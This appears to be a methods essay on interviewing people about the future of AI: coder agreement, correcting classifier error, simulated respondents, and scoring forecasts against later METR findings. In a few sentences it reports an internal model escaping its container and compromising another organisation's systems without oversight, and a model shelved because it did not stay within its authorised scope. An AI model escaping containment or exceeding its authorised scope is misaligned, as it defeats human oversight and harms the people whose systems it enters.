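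Anthropic considers several possible explanations, one of which is that people exaggerate their own part in the work. The participants weren't the people whose conversations it had analysed, and they may use other companies' products for other tasks. They may also rework Claude's output after the chat ends, in which case the records make their use look more automatic than it is.

Both figures could be right, because one counts people and the other counts tasks. Suppose 65 people use AI only to augment their work and give it ten tasks each, while 35 use it only to automate and give it 19 each. Augmentation then accounts for 650 of 1,315 tasks, or 49 per cent, which matches its share of the classified tasks in Anthropic's records. People who hand over whole tasks plausibly give AI more tasks than people who use it to augment their work.

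Participants may still have given flattering answers. In the general group, 69 per cent mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker kept their methods secret from colleagues. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of their work, but one artist put the actual split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Anthropic could learn more by asking participants for permission to compare their interviews with their own records, and by asking what they did with the output afterwards.

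### Coding by hand, and how far two coders agree

A person coding interviews by hand reads them, marks passages that make the same point, names the point, and writes a rule for what counts, which may need revising when borderline cases come up. Suppose the code is "expects companies to keep the system internal". Participant 18, in the interviews on automated AI research, thought that a company would keep its large model to itself and sell cheaper models made from it. One coder might apply the code because the public never gets the best system, while another might not because the public gets something. After discussing it, they might add "yes if the most capable version stays inside the company" to the rule and recheck the transcripts they have already coded.

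Before they discuss anything, the coders should compare the labels they chose separately. In this invented example, two coders have labelled 25 transcripts.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 16 | 2 |
| First coder: no | 2 | 5 |

The two coders agree on 21 of 25 transcripts, or 84 per cent, but they would have agreed on many by chance. Each coder says yes to 18 transcripts, or 72 per cent. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said yes to about 52 per cent of transcripts (0.72 × 0.72) and no to about 8 per cent (0.28 × 0.28), for a total of 60 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 40 percentage points that they achieved. Here it is (0.84 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

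Coders can agree on most answers and still get a low reliability coefficient if nearly every answer gets the same label. In the Copenhagen experiment, the two coders gave identical relevance scores to 93 per cent of the answers, but Guven and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts for chance agreement, of only 0.37. Almost every answer had scored 5 out of 5, so the coders would have agreed on most of them even if they had assigned their scores at random. For specificity, they gave the same score to only 53 per cent of the answers, but alpha was 0.65 because the scores varied more and the coders were seldom more than one point apart. That is still just below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Readers need the full table of labels as well as the coefficient to tell whether a low value reflects frequent disagreement or labels that barely vary.

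Zhang and colleagues had two people code all 428 turns and discuss every disagreement until they settled it. This probably improved the labels, but the researchers didn't calculate an agreement coefficient, so readers can't tell how often the coders disagreed at first.

Two coders can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption. Running the same model twice over the same transcripts is an even weaker check, since it tests only whether the model is consistent.

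### When the classifier makes mistakes

Anthropic classifies interviews by giving Claude a prompt that describes the categories. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well such a classifier works. Sensitivity is the share of interviews containing a particular worry that the classifier labels with that worry. Specificity is the share of interviews without the worry that it does not label with it.

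Suppose the classifier for worries about unreliability has a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. If 223 of 1,000 people raise the worry, the classifier correctly flags 189 of them and wrongly flags 78 of the other 777. That makes 267 people, or 26.7 per cent, which is the figure Anthropic published, although the true share in this example is about 22 per cent. A researcher can recover the true share by subtracting the false-positive rate from the observed share and dividing the result by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here that gives (0.267 − 0.10) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.22.

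With 80,508 interviews, the margin of sampling error is 0.3 points, and the assumed classifier error is about 15 times as large. Interviewing another 80,000 people would not reduce the classifier error.

The two rates are assumptions, but they aren't extreme. Together they imply the classifier labels 89 per cent of interviews correctly. In checks for a different study, Anthropic found that people and Claude agreed on 84.3 to 93.9 per cent of labels, depending on the category. Agreement may be lower when an AI system must find the themes itself. *MimiTalk* cites a comparison in which an AI system reached 71 per cent consistency with human analysts.

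Classification errors matter most for rare views. If a classifier wrongly labelled 10 per cent of the people who didn't mention existential risk, the published figure couldn't be as low as 6.7 per cent, so specificity for this category must have been above 90 per cent. Assuming a sensitivity of 85 per cent, about 2 per cent of users raised existential risk if specificity was 95 per cent, and nearly 7 per cent did if it was 99 per cent. Anyone who quotes the 6.7 per cent as a measure of concern about losing control of AI needs to know which specificity is closer to the true value.

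Reporting the figures to one decimal place also makes the order of the worries look more certain than it is. If specificity was 90 per cent for unreliability but 95 per cent for jobs, and sensitivity was 85 per cent for both, the true figures would be 22.3 and 21.6 per cent, almost a tie. The figures also depend on how a worry is defined. Anthropic got 26.7 per cent for unreliability when it classified answers to the question about concerns, and 37 per cent when it looked for a substantive discussion of unreliability anywhere in the interview.

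Researchers can estimate a classifier's error by having people code a random sample of the same interviews. With a sample of 400, the corrected figure for unreliability would have a margin of about four percentage points either way, assuming the human coders make no mistakes. A range of "roughly 18 to 26 per cent" is less precise than 26.7 per cent, but it better reflects what the interviews can support.

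Classifier errors can also create false connections between answers. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude inferred people's occupations, career stages and fears for their jobs from the same interviews, though the interviewer hadn't asked about most of these directly. It could infer a career stage for only about half of the participants, and 42 per cent gave no clear indication of whether AI had made them more productive. Early-career workers appeared much more worried about losing their jobs. That may be true, but Claude may have inferred both the worry and the career stage from a single remark, such as one that companies no longer hire juniors. Anthropic recommends confirming such findings with surveys that ask directly.

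### One study, two counts

With only 25 interviews on automated AI research, changing a few labels could change a main finding. One researcher developed all the codes, so Field and colleagues could not calculate agreement between coders. They used Claude to sort participants into categories, such as whether a participant expected companies to keep advanced systems internal. Claude read each anonymised transcript in a separate session so that one participant's answers couldn't affect another's label, and it could mark a position as unclear.

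One weakness of the example prompt Field and colleagues published is that it tells Claude what kind of organisation the participant works for. They adapted similar prompts for the other categories, including how clear participants thought the path to automated research was. If those prompts also named the employer, Claude may have been more likely to code an ambiguous transcript as "clear path" when it came from a frontier developer and as "major obstacles" when it came from an academic. The contrast between these two groups is one of the study's main findings. Running the prompts again without the employer would be an easy way to test for this bias.

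The count of people who expected secrecy is more visibly inconsistent. The abstract reports 17 of 25, but in the results only ten of the 20 participants with a clear answer expected companies to keep such systems internal. Even counting the six who said that it depended, the total is 16, so the 17 must include at least one of the four who expected public release or the five whose position was unclear.

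The abstract's weaker wording, "increasingly reserved for internal use", may explain the difference between 17 and ten. Or the 17 may come from the human coder's reading and the ten from Claude's. The 17 could also be a mistake, since the results give the same count for two other findings. Field and colleagues also write that all but one participant acknowledged that AI could come to improve itself, but later that two clearly dismissed the idea. A list of the participants included in each count would settle both questions. Until then, "ten of the 20 who answered clearly" is the safer figure to quote, because readers can see where it comes from.

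### Simulated respondents

Software can make up interview answers as well as ask the questions and code the responses. A simulated respondent is a language model that answers as a particular person might, based on a description of that person or an earlier interview. Simulated respondents cost almost nothing and are always available, which makes them attractive when people are hard to recruit, as when only 25 of 182 researchers reply to an invitation.

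Simulated interviews can be hard to tell from real ones. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), 30 people judged 50 real transcripts from Anthropic Interviewer and 50 that a language model had invented. They were right in 49.3 per cent of 300 judgments, about what chance would give. They judged the invented interviews to be real 70 per cent of the time, and the real ones 69 per cent of the time. A convincing transcript may therefore not contain anyone's actual views. Guven and colleagues guarded against this by having their students come to the university, where they couldn't easily have a chatbot answer for them.

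Predicting what a particular person would say is a harder test. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) used hour-long interviews with 46 people, most of them in their twenties, and had language models predict how each would answer 25 questions. It concludes that interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. A model might infer from an interview that an accountant is cautious, but still fail to predict whether she will keep checking the AI system's ledgers once her workload doubles.

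Models are even less reliable stand-ins for interviewees when the questions are about the future of AI. A frontier developer is worth interviewing largely because of what they have seen inside the company, and a model without that access can only invent details or repeat what others have published. A model playing a member of the public can draw on many stories about robot uprisings, but has no experience of a particular depot or hospital ward. It also can't report what people have come to think since its training ended.

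A thousand simulated respondents from one model are more like one source answering a thousand times than a thousand independent people, and a view that the model never produces will be missing however large the sample. One real participant in the larger study had owned a butcher's shop for more than 20 years, had touched a computer two or three times in his life, and had now started a business with AI. To simulate him, a researcher would first have had to think of such a person and describe him to the model.

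Simulated respondents are more useful for testing interviewers. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tested five AI interviewers on the same 30 simulated participants on each of three topics, including the use of generative AI in office work. Unlike real people, simulated participants can start each interview with no memory of the previous ones. The same interviewers then questioned 450 real people so that the results could be compared. Someone planning interviews with developers could first try the questions on a few simulated developers, rewrite any that draw vague replies, and discard the simulated replies before the first real interview.

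## Dating the answers, asking again and scoring them

Real people's answers go out of date too. Vicsek and Pinter finished interviewing students in Budapest in February 2025, and the journal accepted their article about 17 months later, on 1 July 2026. If time horizons doubled every four months over that period, they grew about 19-fold (2^(17/4)). At the older rate of doubling every seven months, they grew about fivefold.

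METR's measurements are closer to the faster rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists a horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, an 18-fold rise in 14 months. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the rise could be from about 8-fold to 99-fold.

A 19-fold change in what AI systems can do doesn't mean the students' opinions changed much. A wish for a robot that does the washing-up may last for decades, but the next model may overturn a belief that AI can't write a decent song. To judge how outdated an answer is, a reader has to work out which facts it relied on and check whether they are still true.

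Old interviews can also shape newer studies. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 AI experts and warned that results from just a few years ago might be invalid because AI was changing so fast. But Field took the survey's nine statements from 42 of Vael Gates's interviews, which date from early 2022, before ChatGPT, so they could not include any objection that people first thought of after using it. Of the experts surveyed, 42 per cent still agreed with one of the old objections, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to worry about.

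### Budapest before and after ChatGPT

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 students in 2021–22, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another 30 in 2024–25, after the release. Many in the first group had never used an advanced AI system, so they drew their ideas about the future mainly from films. Many in the second group had used ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney or something similar, and based their expectations on that experience. The second group also talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI systems.

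The two groups also differed on creativity. Students in the first group often assumed that AI would not make real art in the foreseeable future, if ever. This assumption had largely disappeared in the second group, and some students worried that AI was already taking over work they had thought only humans could do.

Experience of AI led students to different views of the films. Some thought the films might not be so far-fetched, given how fluently ChatGPT could already talk, while others felt that using it had shown them how much the films exaggerate.

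Vicsek and Pinter describe these differences with words like "many" and "often" instead of giving counts for each group. With 30 people per group, even random samples can differ by up to about 25 percentage points by chance on a view that half the population holds. The change on creativity sounds larger than that, but readers can't check without the counts.

Even a large difference between the groups wouldn't show that any student had changed their mind. A student who was 20 in January 2025 was 17 in January 2022, too young for the first group. That student may have formed a first opinion about AI art after seeing pictures from Midjourney, and the students from the first group may still believe that AI can't make art. Several participants did say that their views had shifted, but people often misremember what they used to think.

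Both groups were aged 19 to 23, so age can't explain the difference, but belonging to a later generation could. To find out, Vicsek and Pinter could interview the first 30 students again, along with a new group aged 19 to 23. If the first 30 now also think AI can make art, people have changed their minds. If only the new group thinks so, the change in opinion comes from a younger generation replacing an older one.

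### A pace that nobody had asked about

Developers can also miss a change. For *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore* (2023), Hautala and Heino interviewed 35 AI and robotics practitioners between autumn 2018 and summer 2019. Nine worked on robotics at universities and 26 in industry. The 26 are probably the same people Hautala and Ahlqvist wrote about, so the two articles shouldn't count as independent evidence.

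Hautala and Heino asked about the best, worst and likely futures. On average, the practitioners expected humans and AI to live together fairly well, close to the best future they could imagine. They expected a mix of good and bad outcomes for inequality and dependence on technology. On economic power, they thought the likely future was close to the worst, with corporations in control.

When their article came out in September 2023, Hautala and Heino added that the practitioners had not anticipated how fast AI would develop and spread. This is weaker evidence of a failed forecast than it seems. The two research questions were about what the futures would be like and how they would come about, not when, so a practitioner who didn't mention speed had not predicted slow progress. Hautala and Ahlqvist reported estimates of 15 to 300 years until AI matches human intelligence. These are closer to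 forecasts, but even the shortest runs until 2034.

The practitioners' expectation about corporate power has proved more accurate. In 2025, Field and colleagues counted only five companies at the frontier. Hautala and Heino had deliberately chosen people outside the largest corporations, which may help explain both results. These practitioners could see how much data and money the big companies had, but not what the leading laboratories were working on.

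### Three ways to ask again

| Design | Who answers | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | New people from the same population | How views in the population shift | Can't show who changed their mind |
| Panel | The same people each time | Who changed their mind, and in which direction | People drop out, and earlier interviews can affect later answers |
| Interviews after an event | People interviewed before the event | How answers differ after it | Other news may explain the difference |

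Repeated samples suit large surveys. The research group AI Impacts has several times asked authors at leading AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2060 in its 2022 survey and 2047 in its 2023 survey. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, so the two populations differed slightly. ChatGPT also came out between the surveys, and Field's survey article says its release significantly affected how participants saw AI progress. The surveys can't show whether the same researchers brought their dates forward or new respondents had shorter timelines.

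A panel could show this, but the researcher has to plan for it from the start. Field and colleagues told participants that they would delete the recordings and, later, the anonymised transcripts. Deleting them protects people who work at secretive companies but makes it hard to compare their answers with what they say two years later. For a panel, the researcher could ask permission to keep the transcripts and have someone outside the project hold the list that links names to participant numbers.

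Panels also shrink. If 70 per cent of participants return each time, a panel of 25 would fall to about 17 in the second wave and 12 in the third, and a group of seven frontier developers would fall to about three by the third wave. Those who leave may differ from those who stay, for example because they have joined a company that forbids interviews. Being interviewed can also change what people believe, as Gates's interviews showed.

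Adding some new people in every wave helps with these problems. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, proposes that CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, run a permanent programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the top companies. Suppose CAISI interviewed each researcher four times, three months apart, and replaced a quarter of the group each time. If newcomers and veterans gave different answers in the same month, the likely cause would be that the veterans had been interviewed before or that some of their group had dropped out. The programme would also let the government compare what researchers expect with what their employers say in public. But researchers might be even more careful with a government interviewer than with an academic one.

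A petition can't serve as a second wave of interviews. Field reports that since the interviews, 1,224 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". This shows that many developers will sign the warning, but not that more of them believe it than in 2025, because nobody offered them the statement then and people who disagree don't sign.

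Some events justify going back to participants early. In July 2026, according to Field, an internal OpenAI model broke out of its container and compromised another organisation's systems without human oversight. An interviewer returning to Field and colleagues' participants the following week should repeat the original questions before mentioning the incident, then ask whether it changed anything. Otherwise, participants may give the answer they think the incident calls for. A third interview six months later would show whether any change had lasted.

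Researchers can learn even more from an incident if their study is already under way. If a researcher schedules 50 interviews over July in random order and an incident becomes public in the middle of the month, the people interviewed before and after it are comparable groups. The researcher still has to ask when each person heard about it, because some people will have first heard only about a hacking attack and learned later that AI agents had carried it out.

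### What to record with each answer

A later researcher can repeat a question properly only if the first one wrote down the circumstances. The record should include:

- the exact date of each interview. Field and colleagues give only August and September 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so readers can't tell who answered before it came out. Vicsek and Pinter put the year in each participant's label, which is better than nothing;
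- the AI systems the person uses, with the version, whether they pay for it and when they last used it. "ChatGPT" isn't enough, because OpenAI keeps changing the model behind the name;
- every definition, word for word. Field's survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science and technology. Someone who expects that in 2040 may expect a weaker kind of AGI in 2030;
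- what the person has recently read or heard about AI. Two people interviewed on the same day may have seen quite different news;
- the edition of any benchmark that the person mentions.

The last item can change a forecast by months. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although no AI system had changed. At the new rate, five doublings take less than 22 months instead of 27.

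### Forty hours, five doublings away

Participant 1 in Field and colleagues' interviews made the easiest prediction to score, because it included a measure (METR's time horizon), a success rate (50 per cent), a doubling time (four months) and a threshold (40 hours). The participant thought reaching 40 hours might take "another five doublings", which implies a starting point of 1.25 hours (40 ÷ 2⁵).

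That starting point was reasonable but already a little old. A thread by tdko on the forum LessWrong gives METR's figures for two leading models from earlier in 2025: 90 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 80 minutes for Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 reached about three hours, as METR now measures it, which is only about 3.7 doublings short of 40 hours. The table shows when a 40-hour horizon would arrive, counting from September 2025.

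| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 hours | May 2027 (20 months) | August 2028 (35 months) |
| 3 hours | December 2026 (15 months) | November 2027 (26 months) |

By the following spring METR was running out of tasks hard enough to find a model's limit, which requires tasks that the model mostly fails. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so nobody could have said then whether a model had reached 40 hours.

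After adding much longer tasks, METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes this from another news outlet, so the exact figures need checking against METR's own. If "about a working week" means a 40-hour horizon at 50 per cent success, models reached it about a year after the interviews, not 20 months.

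Participant 1's date was therefore too cautious, mostly because of the starting point. The rate was nearly right. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from three hours to 40 takes a little over 13 months, and GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5.

This scores the prediction on the measure that Participant 1 chose. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate does not show whether a system is reliable. METR's first time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were more than 14 hours at 50 per cent success but only about one hour at 80 per cent. A listener who took "a 40-hour horizon" to mean that an AI system could safely take over a week's work would have to wait much longer for such a system.

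AI also looks less impressive in work inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that the AI systems could handle with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Participant 1 could be right about METR's chart even if Naam is right about real work.

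Ryan Greenblatt's (2025) review of his own expectations is one of the best examples of scoring. In August 2025, while Field and colleagues were interviewing, he recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. That hadn't happened. He estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before. Readers can check this because he gave a measure, a threshold and a date.

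### Scoring the reasons as well as the results

A prediction can come true for a reason the speaker didn't have in mind, and the reason determines what to expect next. A company that withholds a model to stay ahead of its rivals will probably keep withholding it for as long as they are close behind, but one that is worried about hackers may release it once the safeguards work. Each answer therefore needs separate scores for the predicted outcome and the reason given.

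The best evidence so far on automated AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* in The Indian Express, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

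This fits the path that 17 of the 25 participants had described, from faster tools to collaboration to automation. It also fits Participant 6's view that the change would be gradual. Automation, the stage on which participants disagreed most, hasn't arrived.

Participant 25 had suggested a milestone: a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, measured directly at a frontier company. On average, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. But these figures are self-reports from informal polls and interviews, not direct measurements, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial had misjudged even whether AI sped them up. Progress at Anthropic had only about doubled.

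Fifteen participants had distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. METR's November results support that expectation. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article's explanation is close to one the participants gave. Companies can train a model on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction is a good one.

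The sceptics haven't been right about everything, however. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. "Ideas" is too broad a category to score, because choosing between two ideas and coming up with a useful one are different skills, and AI systems may already be good at the first.

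Participant 23 thought AI models would become more likely to improve themselves rapidly as they became less "spiky", meaning less uneven in their abilities. The METR results count somewhat against this, since progress at Anthropic sped up while models were still much better at code than at judgement. But Participant 23 was talking about runaway improvement, which is more than a doubling of the pace.

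Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is. In any case, several participants expected compute to limit explosive growth, and a company could double its pace long before reaching that limit.

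Chan and colleagues propose measures that companies could publish or report confidentially. Some of them would test what participants said about mechanisms.

| Claim in the interviews | Measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on human checking will stop limiting progress | How researchers spend their time | Checking AI work takes up more and more of it |
| Compute is worth more inside the company | How the company divides its compute | The share that serves customers keeps growing as AI does more research |
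| Companies will need fewer researchers | Number of researchers | The number keeps growing as AI does more research |
| AI will advance faster than people can oversee it | Reviews of errors that got past the checks | The share of errors caught stays the same as progress speeds up |

### Why companies restricted their models

Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer had expected companies to keep models internal if they could do AI research. METR found that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and that three of them had finished training between July and October 2026. But every model is internal before its release, and OpenAI held back GPT-4 for six months. These participants will have been right only if companies keep such models internal for much longer than that, or release only weaker versions to the public, as Participant 18 predicted.

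Competition was the most common reason participants gave for expecting secrecy, appearing in 12 transcripts, while security appeared in only six. Yet OpenAI cited safety and security when it restricted models in 2026. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Few participants seem to have expected a company to hold back a model because the company couldn't control it.

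Field also mentions that the US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Seven participants had expected governments to intervene, but mainly to stop companies from keeping powerful systems to themselves. They correctly predicted that a government would intervene but were wrong about the direction, since the suspension restricted access.

The effect of competition is easier to see in what companies tell outsiders. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So far, companies have cited competition when withholding information and security when withholding models.

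A company that restricts access to a model to keep its advantage may say it is worried about hackers, because that sounds better. Its behaviour offers some evidence of its real reason. A company worried mainly about misuse should be willing to give vetted outsiders access and to relax the limits when its safeguards improve. If it refuses even trusted outsiders while its own researchers use the model every day, competition is a better explanation.

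### Claims that are hard to score

Many answers are too vague to score. Participant 17 expected AI to find ways of making the initial training of models more efficient "by significant margins" within one or two years. The deadline is September 2027 at the latest, but one reader might accept a gain of 5 per cent and another might want 50. Two people who don't know what happened should decide in advance what would count, set aside any claim on which they can't agree, and report how many they set aside. If 25 interviews contain 60 predictions, and 12 of the 15 that are clear enough to score come true, the accuracy of the other 45 is still unknown.

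Other claims are conditional. Participant 4 thought that the FBI would raid a company that kept a research-capable AI system to itself. If no company keeps such a system to itself, the claim is neither right nor wrong. It is wrong only if a company does this, the government knows, and the FBI does not raid it.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. After the hacking incidents of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If the companies slow down and automated research arrives late, participants who expected it early will look wrong, partly because others shared their concerns. The scorer should then check whether the predicted chain of events had started and at which step somebody stopped it. Optimistic predictions can instead attract money that helps them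 come true.

Hindsight affects both the people who predicted and the people who score them. Mowshowitz writes that METR's findings at Anthropic didn't surprise him and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. His lack of surprise can't be scored without an earlier estimate. He also recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which is specific enough to test. That looks too low next to METR's figure of 1.9 times. But METR attributes only "most" of the extra 0.9 to AI. If "most" means more than half, AI's contribution would be 1.45 times or more. At the lower end of METR's interval, 1.5 times, it could be as little as 1.25, which is within Greenblatt's range. His estimate was probably too low, at least for Anthropic, but the evidence doesn't rule it out.

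Interviewers' summaries can also change over time. Field and colleagues reported in their paper that two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Five months later, Field wrote in an essay that the researchers interviewed "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible". The paper counts five participants who clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, while the essay says that all the participants agreed on the need for more visibility.

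The essay also lists milestones that AI systems have passed "since the interviews". One is top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that in July 2025, and Participant 1 mentioned it in the interview as having already happened. Another is a research paper by an AI system that passed peer review at a workshop, which the company Sakana announced even earlier, in March 2025. A third is more likely to have come after the interviews. It is a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that changes code, trains a model and keeps the changes that help. Anyone scoring the interviews should use the original transcripts, or at least the original paper, and check the date of each milestone.

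### How forecasting panels have done

Forecasting panels avoid some of these problems, but their record on AI is mixed. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict what the best scores on several benchmarks would be in June 2022. They expected about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best system scored 50 per cent. They were closer on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures, expecting 70 per cent when the best score was 67 per cent.

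In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record on earlier questions, expected it in 2035. It happened in 2025, earlier than either group's median forecast.

These panels underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, but panels can also overestimate AI. The experts who predicted the result of METR's 2025 trial thought AI would cut the time developers took by nearly 40 per cent, but AI increased it. People may underestimate how fast AI gets better at tests and overestimate how much it helps with real work. Three studies are too few to establish this, and the errors about mathematics are probably not independent, since a single advance in AI reasoning can raise every mathematics score.

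Interviewees give so few numbers that nobody can say whether they do better than panels. Interviewers could make a comparison possible by turning the clearest claim in each interview into a question with a number and a deadline. For example, they could have asked Participant 1 for the probability that METR would report a 40-hour horizon by the end of 2026. They could have asked the other 24 participants and a panel the same question, and all of them would now have a score.
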